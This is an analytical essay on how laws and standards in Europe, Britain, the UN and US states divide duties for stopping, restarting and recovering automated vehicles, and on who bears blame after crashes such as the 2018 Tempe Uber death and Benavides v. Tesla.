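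The objection is still reasonable where an operator makes an existing duty more demanding. Drivers learned to keep their distance in traffic where cars seldom brake hard without a visible reason. If lost radio links made such stops common, the drivers behind would face a danger that the existing duty was not meant to cover. Similarly, firefighters have always cleared obstructions, but they did not previously have to wait on a company's hotline to do it.

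A useful test of what to expect from other road users and emergency crews is whether they would owe the same effort to a car with a human driver. Drivers already have to brake for any broken-down vehicle, but firefighters would not otherwise have to learn how to move each company's robotaxi. A company that needs them to learn this should first get the fire department's agreement, and provide the training and a staffed phone line.

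The automated car also has duties to other road users. Meyna and colleagues conclude that an automatic stop must be understandable and foreseeable to them. Following drivers can fairly be required to react only if the car gives them a reasonable chance to do so, by braking no harder than necessary and switching on its hazard lights early. Even then, some drivers will be too close or looking elsewhere. A manufacturer that can foresee this must allow for it in the design, even though those drivers are also at fault.

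## How standards and laws divide the duties

A manufacturer can plan for drivers who follow too closely, but only a law or a contract can oblige someone to staff a control desk, fetch a stranded car or answer a fire crew's call. Lawmakers have divided these duties differently, and some have given people duties they cannot carry out.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

A framework published in 2012 offers a way to check such a division. It came out of European research on highly automated cars, including a project called HAVEit, and Kröger and Brettin take their definition of a transition from it. The framework separates four things:

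- Ability is having the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. It includes resources such as time, tools and staff.
- Authority is what somebody may do, including whether they may pass control to someone else.
- Control is actually influencing what happens.
- Responsibility is a duty that somebody receives beforehand and has to answer for afterwards.

A young child crossing a road with a parent has little ability to judge the traffic, so the parent decides when to cross and is responsible for that decision.

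The framework's conditions are that nobody's authority should exceed their ability, and nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority. If *B*, *A* and *R* are the sets of tasks for which one party has ability, authority and responsibility, this means

*R* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *B*.

Nobody should be responsible for a task they lack the authority and ability to perform. Under the framework, whoever had more control should also bear more of the responsibility.

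Designers sometimes break these conditions on purpose. In the HAVEit cars, the automation could take over in an emergency if the driver was too slow, but the driver kept the authority to take back control. The law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

The conditions can hold even when a task is assigned to nobody. For example, if a law gives nobody the job of towing away a broken-down car, then nobody has a towing duty they cannot perform. A second check is therefore needed to confirm that every task has somebody responsible for it.

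### What is in force, and why

SAE International's taxonomy, J3016, is not legally binding by itself and does not specify who deals with the vehicle after the fallback. Lawmakers do borrow from it, however. For a permit to test driverless cars, California requires a company to certify that the cars meet SAE International's description of Level 4 or 5.

Nolte and colleagues point out that lawmakers in Europe have to pass rules before a manufacturer can introduce automated driving technology there, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. This can put European companies at a disadvantage, and it partly explains why the European rules are so detailed.

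Germany legislated early, and its law on autonomous driving took effect on 28 July 2021, according to *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*, a newsletter from the law firm Luther. The bill gave the lack of harmonised international rules as a reason for acting. The law permits driverless vehicles in approved operating areas if a natural person, the technical supervisor, can intervene. The implementing regulation, the AFGBV, followed in 2022 and sets duties for the manufacturer, the technical supervisor and the vehicle's keeper, meaning the person or company that runs it.

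*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles for predefined areas, fixed routes and car parks. Member states can still regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic. A manufacturer may include a "remote intervention operator" in its safety concept but does not have to. Switzerland's ordinance, in force since 1 March 2025, allows driverless vehicles on approved routes if an operator supervises them.

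The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers Great Britain, became law on 20 May 2024, but many of its duties depend on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. The Act distinguishes vehicles with a user-in-charge, who sits where they could take control, from vehicles without one, which need a licensed operator.

The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is not yet in force because countries can object until the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) says one aim is to prevent a patchwork of national rules.

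The UN regulation relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented safety case and reports from vehicles in use than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The international carmakers' association, OICA, welcomed the result because it bridges different certification systems. China's delegate said that its national regulation builds on the draft but adds more detailed requirements.

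The United States has no comparable federal rules. In January, NHTSA invited comments on a parallel UN text in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). If the UN forum adopts that text, each country that signed the relevant agreement should begin its own process to adopt all or part of it, or explain in writing why it cannot. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that the comment period runs until at least 31 July 2027.

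Binding American rules on driverless services come mostly from the states. California passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024, giving companies new duties towards police and emergency crews from 1 July 2026. Texas passed Senate Bill 2807 in 2025, requiring state authorisation for driverless commercial services, and the authorisation rules took effect in 2026. Both states acted after robotaxis obstructed emergency crews.

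### The duties compared

The table covers Level 4 vehicles unless it states otherwise.

| Rules | Detecting the limit | Stopping | Deciding to restart | Removing the vehicle | Helping emergency crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016 | ADS; a Level 3 user must also respond to evident vehicle failures | User at Level 3; ADS at Levels 4 and 5 | Not assigned | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| Germany | Vehicle | Vehicle, by itself or at the supervisor's command | Supervisor approves a manoeuvre | Immediate removal if the stop creates a hazard | Vehicle obeys traffic rules; supervisor contacts the occupants and takes safety measures |
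| EU | ADS | ADS; operator or passengers can request a stop | ADS self-checks, the operator, or both | Operator can request a move at up to 6 km/h; the rest is in the manufacturer's manual | ADS interacts safely with crews; manual gives authorities instructions |
| Switzerland | ADS | ADS | Operator checks and accepts a manoeuvre | Somebody at the site drives it if the ADS cannot | ADS obeys traffic rules |
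| Great Britain | ADS, through a transition demand; licensed operator if there is no user-in-charge | Vehicle, if the user does not take over | User, by driving; otherwise the operator | Operator, with details left to regulations | Operator, with details left to regulations |
| UN regulation | ADS | ADS, or a user if the feature relies on one | Mainly the manufacturer's safety case | Mainly national law | Mainly national law |
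| California | ADS | ADS | Company | Company | Company provides a phone line and voice link, and obeys orders to clear an area |
| Texas | ADS | ADS | Company | Company, with a plan that explains how crews can move the vehicle | Company provides the plan and a contact |

The rules agree more closely on detection and stopping, which are tasks for the vehicle, than on the later tasks, which need people.

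### Keeping the vehicle fit to drive

German law gives the vehicle's keeper most of the duties that begin long before a fault. The keeper has to maintain the vehicle, have it checked and make sure that somebody performs the technical supervisor's tasks. Kleemann and Arzt (2021) observed in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland* that a private person who wants a car only for their own use could hardly fulfil these duties.

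Here, responsibility clearly exceeds ability. A family that wanted its car available at any hour would need a supervisor for all 168 hours of the week, which is more than four full-time jobs. The framework counts hired help as part of ability, so a company that supervised thousands of private cars could solve the problem, but until such services exist, the law suits fleets much better than families.

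The German industry association Bitkom argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that a complete check of each vehicle every 90 days is disproportionate, because the vehicles continuously diagnose themselves and already undergo periodic inspections. It also considers the compulsory test drive before departure unnecessary.

A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would need about 11 complete checks a day. If every vehicle also needed a ten-minute test drive each day, the drives would take 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. That is a considerable expense for a service meant to save on drivers. But self-diagnosis cannot reveal a fault in the diagnostic system, so some outside check is worth keeping. Bitkom wants such duties to depend on risk, which could mean checking a vehicle more often after a fault and less often if its record is clean.

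For automated valet parking, the EU makes the manufacturer alone responsible for compliance with the requirements, regardless of who else helps to run the system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which took effect on 24 March, lifts the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle with this feature. The Commission reasoned that the technology was ready for large-scale production and that UN rules on steering and braking had caught up. The cars may drive at up to 30 km/h.

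A car park's owner may install the sensors that guide the cars, and can move a barrier overnight. The manufacturer would then be responsible for a place it does not control. The amendment therefore requires contracts or other arrangements with the organisations involved, and an operating manual that names the responsible people and explains how to assess planned changes. These measures give the manufacturer some authority to match its responsibility, but they do not help if the owner moves the barrier without telling anyone.

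### Noticing the limit

At Level 2, the law makes the driver fully responsible for reaching a safe state. The UN rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, accept that a system may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules when it changes lane or makes a similar manoeuvre, but state that the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". The same rules acknowledge that drivers may rely on the system too much, and making drivers legally responsible doesn't make inattentive ones any more able to compensate.

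Level 3 is harder because the user may look away. German law, as shown in Haufe's *§§ 1*, treats anyone who activates the automation and uses it to control the car as the driver, even while they are not steering. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must take over without delay when the system requests it or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

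The duty to respond to a request passes the framework's test if the request is clear and early enough. The duty to notice obvious circumstances passes when a tyre bursts, but not when a radar fails without any sign. A car heading for a closed lane lies between these cases, because anyone looking through the windscreen would see the problem but someone lawfully reading would not. The law would be fairer if "obvious" meant obvious to a person using the system as permitted.

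SAE International similarly expects a Level 3 user to respond to an evident vehicle failure even without a take-over request. J3016 only describes this as the user's role, while German law makes it a duty.

The British Act protects the user more. While the automated feature is driving, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. The immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over after a transition demand runs out. The law commissions that designed the scheme reasoned that someone who is not driving should not face charges for how the car is driven.

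Under the Act, a car can be authorised only if the user can perceive a transition demand and has enough time to prepare, and the car can cope safely if they do not respond. These conditions are meant to match the user's responsibility to their ability. A user who has a stroke while preparing to take over cannot do so, but the safety of the people around the car does not depend on it.

Under EU Regulation 2022/1426, a vehicle with both a manual and a fully automated mode may switch between them only at a standstill, so nobody inside has to be ready to take over while it is moving. The vehicle therefore stops whenever the ADS meets a limit it cannot handle. When the ADS reaches the edge of its operational design domain (ODD), it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) and warn the operator, if there is one.

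The UN regulation covers features with and without a fallback user, which makes a single rule difficult. In April 2026, experts working on the draft recommended deleting an explanation of how fallback would differ between two classes of feature, because the group had not fully explored the subject. They left it for the next phase of work, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Ordering the stop

German and EU law both let people trigger a stop that the vehicle then carries out. The *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), from Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, defines the risk-minimal state as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The vehicle can reach this state on its own or at the supervisor's command. Under the EU rules, passengers must also have a way to request a stop.

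A passenger may not know whether the car is in a tunnel or approaching a level crossing. This is consistent with the framework's conditions, because the passenger has the authority to request a stop but not to choose the place. The ADS still has to look for the safest place, taking account of the traffic and the road. The passenger contributes information the ADS may lack, such as that somebody on board is ill.

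Under German law, the supervisor need not watch the vehicle all the time. If the radio link fails, the vehicle must stop by itself. This division is sensible because a supervisor without a link cannot act and so should not be responsible for the manoeuvre.

### Approving a restart

The most serious mismatch arises once the vehicle has stopped. In Germany, the ADS can propose a manoeuvre for continuing the trip, which the supervisor evaluates and approves. If the vehicle asks for an alternative, the supervisor must suggest one, and the ADS then checks it. Kröger and Brettin report that the Swiss operator likewise checks the proposed manoeuvres and accepts one or chooses among them.

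The supervisor has the authority to approve and is responsible for the decision, but gets most of the information from the vehicle that has just failed. The EU rules require cameras that show the remote operator the inside of the vehicle and its surroundings. These cameras help the operator see a person in the road, but they are part of the failed vehicle and may have lost power or be covered in the mud that caused the stop.

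Suppose 1,000 vehicles stop and the cause persists in 100 of them. In 20 of those 100, the fault has also damaged the vehicle's ability to diagnose itself. If self-checks miss 5% of the faults in the other 80 and half of those in the 20, they report 14 faulty vehicles as healthy (4 + 10). A supervisor who sees only the self-check result will approve all 14. If a second source, such as a passenger's description or a roadside camera, reveals half of these faults, seven remain undetected.

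German law takes some account of this problem. The supervisor has to approve a manoeuvre only if the vehicle's data make it possible to assess the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic. In principle, this limits supervisors' responsibility to what they can judge, and it protects those who know that information is missing. In the example, however, the data from the 14 vehicles would look complete, so the condition would not protect a supervisor who had no way of knowing that anything was missing.

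A 2026 paper from the research service of the Bundestag lists technical supervision as a new subject of liability, so the supervisor has a lot at stake. The keeper usually decides on staffing, equipment and the number of vehicles assigned to each desk, and the supervisor has little influence over these decisions. By the framework's reasoning, the keeper should answer for errors that result from them.

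The EU rule is looser than ISO's 2024 standard because it allows the ADS to clear itself through self-checks. A manufacturer can satisfy both by always involving an operator, but an operator who only repeats the self-check's result adds delay without improving safety.

A better rule would require a source of information that the fault could not have affected, at least where a wrong decision could kill someone. The supervisor should also be free to refuse approval without proving that something is wrong. After a refusal, however, the vehicle stays where it is until somebody moves it.

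### Moving a vehicle that cannot restart

On its own, the EU's restart condition would keep a car with a broken radar in a live lane. But the regulation's definitions let an operator ask the ADS, after an MRM, to use its "remaining performance" to take the vehicle to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The regulation does not explain how this fits with the restart condition. The sensible reading is that leaving a dangerous spot is an exception, and the European Commission should say so.

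The operator "shall not drive" the vehicle, and the ADS performs the driving task throughout. The operator may therefore request the move, but only the ADS can carry it out. It cannot do so if the fault has left it unable to steer or detect its surroundings.

The speed limit also restricts where the power is useful. At 6 km/h, a vehicle needs 30 seconds to cover 50 metres. If one car arrives every three seconds, ten will come up behind it in that time. Reaching a refuge 800 metres away would take eight minutes, and 160 cars would come up behind. The power suits a shuttle in a town or on a campus, where other vehicles can easily slow down. On a fast motorway, it is useful mainly for the last few metres to the shoulder.

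If the ADS cannot move the vehicle, a person has to go to it. The EU rules allow manual driving at up to 6 km/h after an MRM, including by remote control from no more than ten metres away with a direct view of the vehicle. The Swiss ordinance also requires somebody on site in this case, according to Kröger and Brettin. A person on site sees the surroundings directly, so they can judge far better than a remote supervisor whether the way is clear. However, the vehicle stays where it is until they arrive.

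These rules do not guarantee that anyone will recover a stopped vehicle. The EU leaves the instructions to the manufacturer's operating manual, which the transport company and the authorities receive. Germany's requirement to remove a hazardous vehicle immediately is firmer, but nobody can meet it on a motorway if the nearest suitable tow truck is 40 minutes away. Bitkom's objections include the rule on vehicles in a risk-minimal state. A workable duty would make the keeper arrange recovery before the service starts, with a maximum response time for each type of road. The keeper could then work out the cost and hire the necessary staff, and could be held to the response times.

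### Answering the police and fire crews

The EU rules require the ADS to interact safely with police officers, road workers and emergency staff. Germany's general duty to obey traffic rules also covers police instructions, although before the law passed the Bundesrat (2021) asked for an explicit provision on officers' signals and directions. These duties apply to a working ADS, so they are of little use to a fire crew facing a car that has shut down.

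California and Texas deal with that case more directly. California's Assembly Bill 1777 requires a company to provide a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and a device in each car for speaking to the company's remote staff. When officials order cars out of an area, the company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. Police officers, who have no driver to cite, can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. Texas requires a plan that tells emergency crews how to contact the company's staff, recognise whether the automation is on and get the vehicle off the road.

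The phone line and the plan give a fire crew some of the help it needs when a driverless car blocks its way, but they also require training. If a department has 1,500 firefighters and five robotaxi companies operate in its city, training every firefighter for one hour per company each year takes 7,500 hours, roughly the working time of four people. A common procedure for all companies would greatly reduce that time. NHTSA's planned guidance on emergency crews could provide one, but following it would be voluntary.

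The company's two-minute duty passes the test on an ordinary day, since the company has the authority and the technical means to redirect its cars, but it may fail during a power cut like San Francisco's. The company also meets the duty by sending the instruction, even if a car with a failed sensor still blocks the fire engine. A duty to clear the street within a fixed time would serve the crew better. To fulfil it, the company would need people close enough to move the car by hand.

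## Who answers when compensation fails

Suppose a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and the patient dies. The company may have met its legal duty by passing on the order to clear the street, but the family will still want to know who answers for the death.

### Duties held beforehand and blame assigned afterwards

Philosophers distinguish prospective responsibility, a duty someone holds before anything happens, from retrospective responsibility, having to answer for what did happen. The 2012 framework of ability, authority, control and responsibility treats them as two parts of the same responsibility, and often they are. A mechanic who fails to check a car's brakes when required to will normally answer for the crash that follows.

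Duty, blame and payment can fall on different parties. Suppose a contractor agrees to clean a robotaxi's cameras every night but misses one. The next day the car stops because its cameras are too dirty, a remote assistant misreads the blurred picture and approves a move, and the car hits a cyclist. The contractor failed in its duty, but the newspapers blame the assistant and the company's insurer pays.

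After a crash, a safety investigator looks for causes that somebody could remove, a criminal court decides whether a person or company is guilty of an offence, and a civil court decides who pays. Because they address different questions, they can reach different answers without any of them being wrong. Lawmakers also deliberately separate duty from blame, as Britain does by giving the user-in-charge immunity for how the car drives itself.

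### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can justly be blamed for some of the harm done by machines that learn. He held that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. But a machine that learns from experience, he argued, changes its own rules while in use, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict or control it.

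The first premise is too strong. A dog's owner cannot predict whom the dog will bite, but still answers for letting it off the lead. Similarly, a company that puts cars on the road knowing they will misread some situations has chosen to take that risk. The premise about learning also fits cars poorly, because developers generally train, test and release driving software as a fixed version. The gap remains only when a careful company's car meets a situation nobody imagined. In that case nobody may be to blame, just as nobody is when a driver has a heart attack without warning, and insurance can still pay the victim. A conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), notes that recent replies to the problem treat such cases as more tractable than they first appear.

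In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human nearest to an automated system can protect the system and its makers by absorbing the blame for a failure that person barely controlled. A car's crumple zone similarly protects the people inside by giving way in a crash. Elish reasoned that designers, managers and operators share control of a complex system, but the public and the courts still look for the last person who could have acted. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

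The person nearest to a failure can still be at fault, so Elish's account needs a way to tell a scapegoat from a careless operator. The framework's conditions provide one, since they depend on what that person could have seen and done in the time available. Because Elish's cases are meant to illustrate the idea, they also can't show how often blame is misplaced.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard that would prevent both problems in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It has two conditions:

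- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that they are responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a human driver. A driverless shuttle could meet both, and a car could fail both even with someone in the driver's seat, if that person is bored and badly trained. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 failed the tracking condition because it moved when everyone at the company would have wanted it to stay still.

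The standard is hard to apply when reasons conflict. If a passenger wants the car to drive on and a fire crew wants it out of the street, the conditions do not determine whose reasons count for more. Tracing is also easy to satisfy if one well-informed engineer is enough, since that engineer may have had no power to delay the launch. The framework's requirement that responsibility not exceed authority would fix this problem. But the standard is mainly a guide for designers, and it gives a court little help in dividing fault between two parties who both failed.

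### Whom people blame when both make mistakes

Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020) tested the idea behind the crumple zone in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. American participants read short fictional stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who had to correct mistakes. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame on a scale from 0 to 100. In most of the studies they also rated how much each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

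In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whoever made the mistake, with no reliable difference between human and machine. In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. In these cases, the human received more blame than the machine in all five studies.

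| Study | Participants analysed | Stories | Extra blame for the human (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786, recruited online | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382, recruited online | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389, recruited online | Dilemmas: one death or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375, recruited online | Realistic news articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Realistic news articles | 2.6 |

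The gap is consistently in the same direction, but its size varies. The representative sample is the best guide to the general public, and its gap is small, at 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The result for the dilemmas is less firm than the others. The preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), reported no effect there, but the published analysis, which leaves out some of the data and uses a simpler statistical model, found one.

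Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked whether people consider the driver's ability when assigning blame. They gave each of 250 people with driving licences one of five stories. In every story, a partly automated car drove well for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over, and the driver failed to do so. The driver had been paying attention, choosing a podcast, reading the news or letting their mind wander, for a shorter or longer time.

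Participants understood that distraction made the driver less aware and less able to avoid the crash, but this made no measurable difference to the responsibility they assigned. Nor did it matter whether the driver had become distracted on purpose or had drifted off. In the statistical model, the manufacturer's responsibility rating was about 56 points below the driver's, and the car's was about 65 points below the driver's. Under the 2012 framework, responsibility should fall as ability does. Beckers and colleagues call the mismatch between that framework and the participants' ratings a culpability gap.

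Their evidence supports Elish more directly than the blame studies do, but it has limits. The median participant was 25 years old, and 137 of the 250 had never driven a partly automated car. Nobody told the participants how badly people monitor automation, so better-informed participants might answer differently. Many also reasoned, sensibly, that the driver had agreed to supervise and had not done so.

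Peng Liu of Tianjin University and colleagues found that people assign more blame when the automation causes a crash than when the human driver does, according to the Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*. Participants also judged the automation's crash to be more severe and thought the victim should receive more money. However, *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no difference in blame between humans and machines in three studies with 628 participants. In the stories used in these studies, the human and the machine acted independently, and participants blamed whichever had broken a rule.

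These results are consistent if blame depends on assigned roles. Liu's team compared crashes in which only one party was at fault, and Meier and colleagues described a human who was not supervising the machine. The human receives extra blame mainly when the human and the machine both fail and were both meant to be part of the same safety arrangement. A failed handover meets those conditions, though none of these studies tested a Level 3 user who had permission to look away.

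### The pedestrian death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's ADS, which was still in development, was in control. A safety driver sat at the wheel to watch the road and step in if necessary. The federal investigation report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

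| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The safety driver looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | The ADS detects the pedestrian but classifies them as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 s | The ADS determines that a collision is imminent and leaves the response to the safety driver |
| About 1 s | The safety driver looks up |
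| 0.02 s | The safety driver starts to steer; the car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Uber's design ruled out emergency braking when it could only soften a crash, not prevent it. If the car had instead begun braking at 7 m/s² about 16 metres from the pedestrian, 0.3 seconds after it recognised the danger, it would have hit them at about 33 km/h. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking while its ADS was driving.

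The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of safety drivers and lack of measures against complacency, as well as the impaired pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also explained that it does not assign fault or blame, and that the law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

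Uber settled privately with members of the victim's family soon after the crash. As Awad and colleagues recount, a county prosecutor cleared the company of criminal liability in 2019. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Visual Expert, a commentary site on human perception, calls it surprising that the NTSB accepted the evidence on how badly people monitor automation and still named the driver as the probable cause. The objection has force, because the NTSB itself called long visual distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and a company can foresee a typical effect. Uber's in-car cameras recorded what its drivers were doing, but the company rarely checked the recordings.

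The safety driver was still partly responsible for the crash, having broken a clear duty by choosing to stream a television show. NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Elish's account fits the aftermath better than the crash itself, because NTSB found serious failings by both the driver and the company, but only the driver was convicted. The prosecutor may have had good legal reasons for pursuing only the driver, since it is easier to prove that somebody was looking at a phone than that a company's safety culture amounted to a crime.

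### Benavides v. Tesla

The second case concerns driver assistance. Tesla's Autopilot was a Level 2 feature, so the driver remained responsible for the driving throughout.

On 25 April 2019, the driver of a Tesla Model S in Florida had Autopilot on and bent down to pick up a phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

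In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% at fault and the driver responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, so the jury must have valued the whole loss at about $130 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court ignored a limit in Florida law. If the court based the limit on Tesla's $43 million in compensation, the company would owe about $172 million in total. A bill to restrict such claims against makers of advanced driving systems had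 died in a Florida Senate committee in March.

Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would tend to excuse the manufacturer when both the driver and the car make mistakes. This jury put most of the fault on the driver for looking away, but it also held Tesla responsible for its product. One verdict cannot refute a prediction about a tendency, particularly while an appeal is pending. It does show that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when the driver had a duty to supervise the car.

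### The same mistakes at Level 3 and without a driver

Both people were doing something that a Level 3 user is allowed to do. If a Level 3 car made the same error as the Uber car on a road where its ADS is allowed to drive, the user could be reading when the ADS recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. In experiments, the average take-over lasts more than twice as long.

The safety driver's duty to watch the road explains an apparent disagreement about the Tempe crash. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, discuss it as one of the crashes in which automation needs a person and leaves them too little time. NTSB found that there was probably enough time, but it counted from when an attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian, because the safety driver had a duty to watch. For a Level 3 user without that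 duty, the time starts with the take-over request. The main reason for holding the user responsible then disappears, and responsibility for the error lies with whoever designed and approved the ADS.

The Level 3 user can still be at fault for ignoring a request, falling asleep or interfering with an automatic stop. Fault is harder to assign when a user responds after eight seconds, misjudges the traffic and swerves into another car. The ADS set the conditions for that takeover, and few people can fully assess motorway traffic in eight seconds, but the crash looks like ordinary bad driving because the user was in control at that moment. If the public judges such users as the participants in Beckers and colleagues' study judged drivers, it will recognise the difficulty and blame them anyway. Courts would do better to ask how a competent user would have coped with the same request.

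Benavides suggests that blaming the user will be a weaker defence for manufacturers at Level 3. The jury held Tesla partly liable even though the driver was supposed to be watching the road. That argument took two-thirds of the fault off Tesla, and a company that tells its customers they may look away has given it up. Cases under other laws or with different facts could end differently, and the appeals court may still change the Benavides verdict.

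In the second study by Awad and colleagues, participants gave the machine in a fully automated car a blame score of about 76, but they still gave the person inside about 33, although that person could not have done anything. In a car with no driver, the remote operator is more likely than the passenger to take the blame for a failure they had little control over. A company may be tempted to blame an operator who approved a bad manoeuvre, just as investigators in Tempe started with the person nearest the controls. Whether that is fair depends on what the operator could see, how many cars were waiting, and whether refusing was a real option. In the Cruise case, however, the state acted against the company.

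### Does sharing responsibility dilute it?

If the vehicle's maker, its operators and other road users all share the work of reaching a safe state, each may take less care and expect the others to answer for any failure. This is roughly what happened with some of Uber's checks, which nobody took responsibility for because the responsibility was shared.

The experiments support part of this worry. In the second blame study, Awad and colleagues also asked about cars with only one driver, so readers can compare blame for the same mistake with and without a second driver.

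| Who was driving when both failed to avoid the pedestrian | Blame for the human | Blame for the machine or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Machine, with a human as backup | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Human, with a machine as backup | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

Adding a machine lowers the human's blame by 3 to 6 points, while adding a human lowers the machine's by 16 to 27, so sharing dilutes blame mostly for the manufacturer. Meier and colleagues found a more even pattern in their third study, where blaming either party more went with blaming the other less. In another experiment, *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants judging crash stories held the driver about half a standard deviation less responsible when an AI assistant was active.

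The total amount of blame can vary, however. The two ratings add up to about 130 points when the machine drives with a human as backup, and to 108 when it drives alone. This makes sense because causes are not shares of a fixed total. Suppose the motorway car stops in the middle lane although it could have reached the shoulder, and a lorry driver who is looking at a phone runs into it. Avoiding either failure would have prevented the crash, and neither failure excuses the other.

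Money is different because the shares of a loss must add up to 100%. Dividing a loss can weaken the incentive to prevent harm, as the figures from Benavides illustrate. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of such a crash by one percentage point. With a loss of $130 million, it prevents an average of $1.3 million of harm a year, which is more than it costs. But a manufacturer that expects to pay only its third of the loss would save about $430,000 a year by installing the safeguard, so it leaves it out. The driver bears the rest of the loss but cannot redesign the car.

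The punitive damages raise the manufacturer's expected saving to $2.4 million, or to $1.7 million under the limit the attorneys general want. Either amount makes the safeguard worth buying. A law requiring the safeguard would have the same effect without someone having to die first. Some legal systems instead let the victim claim the full amount from any party at fault, who must then recover the others' shares. This protects the victim when one of those parties has no money, but it can make a wealthy company pay for someone else's carelessness.

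Named duties can therefore coexist with shared liability. Uber's arrangements show why naming them matters. Its test cars had once carried two people, and NTSB found that removing the second increased the demands on the remaining driver and took away a layer of protection. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person and began monitoring drivers' attention in real time. As far as NTSB could judge, sharing the work between two people made the tests safer. However, the company seldom reviewed the recordings, although it could have.

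No list of duties will be complete. A barrier is moved overnight, a power cut darkens the traffic signals, or a car stops in a place that no contract covers. Someone has to answer for unassigned tasks, and the strongest candidate is the company that decides each day whether its cars operate. A privately owned car has no such company. The nearest equivalent is the manufacturer, because it chose where the ADS may drive and can withdraw that permission with a software update.
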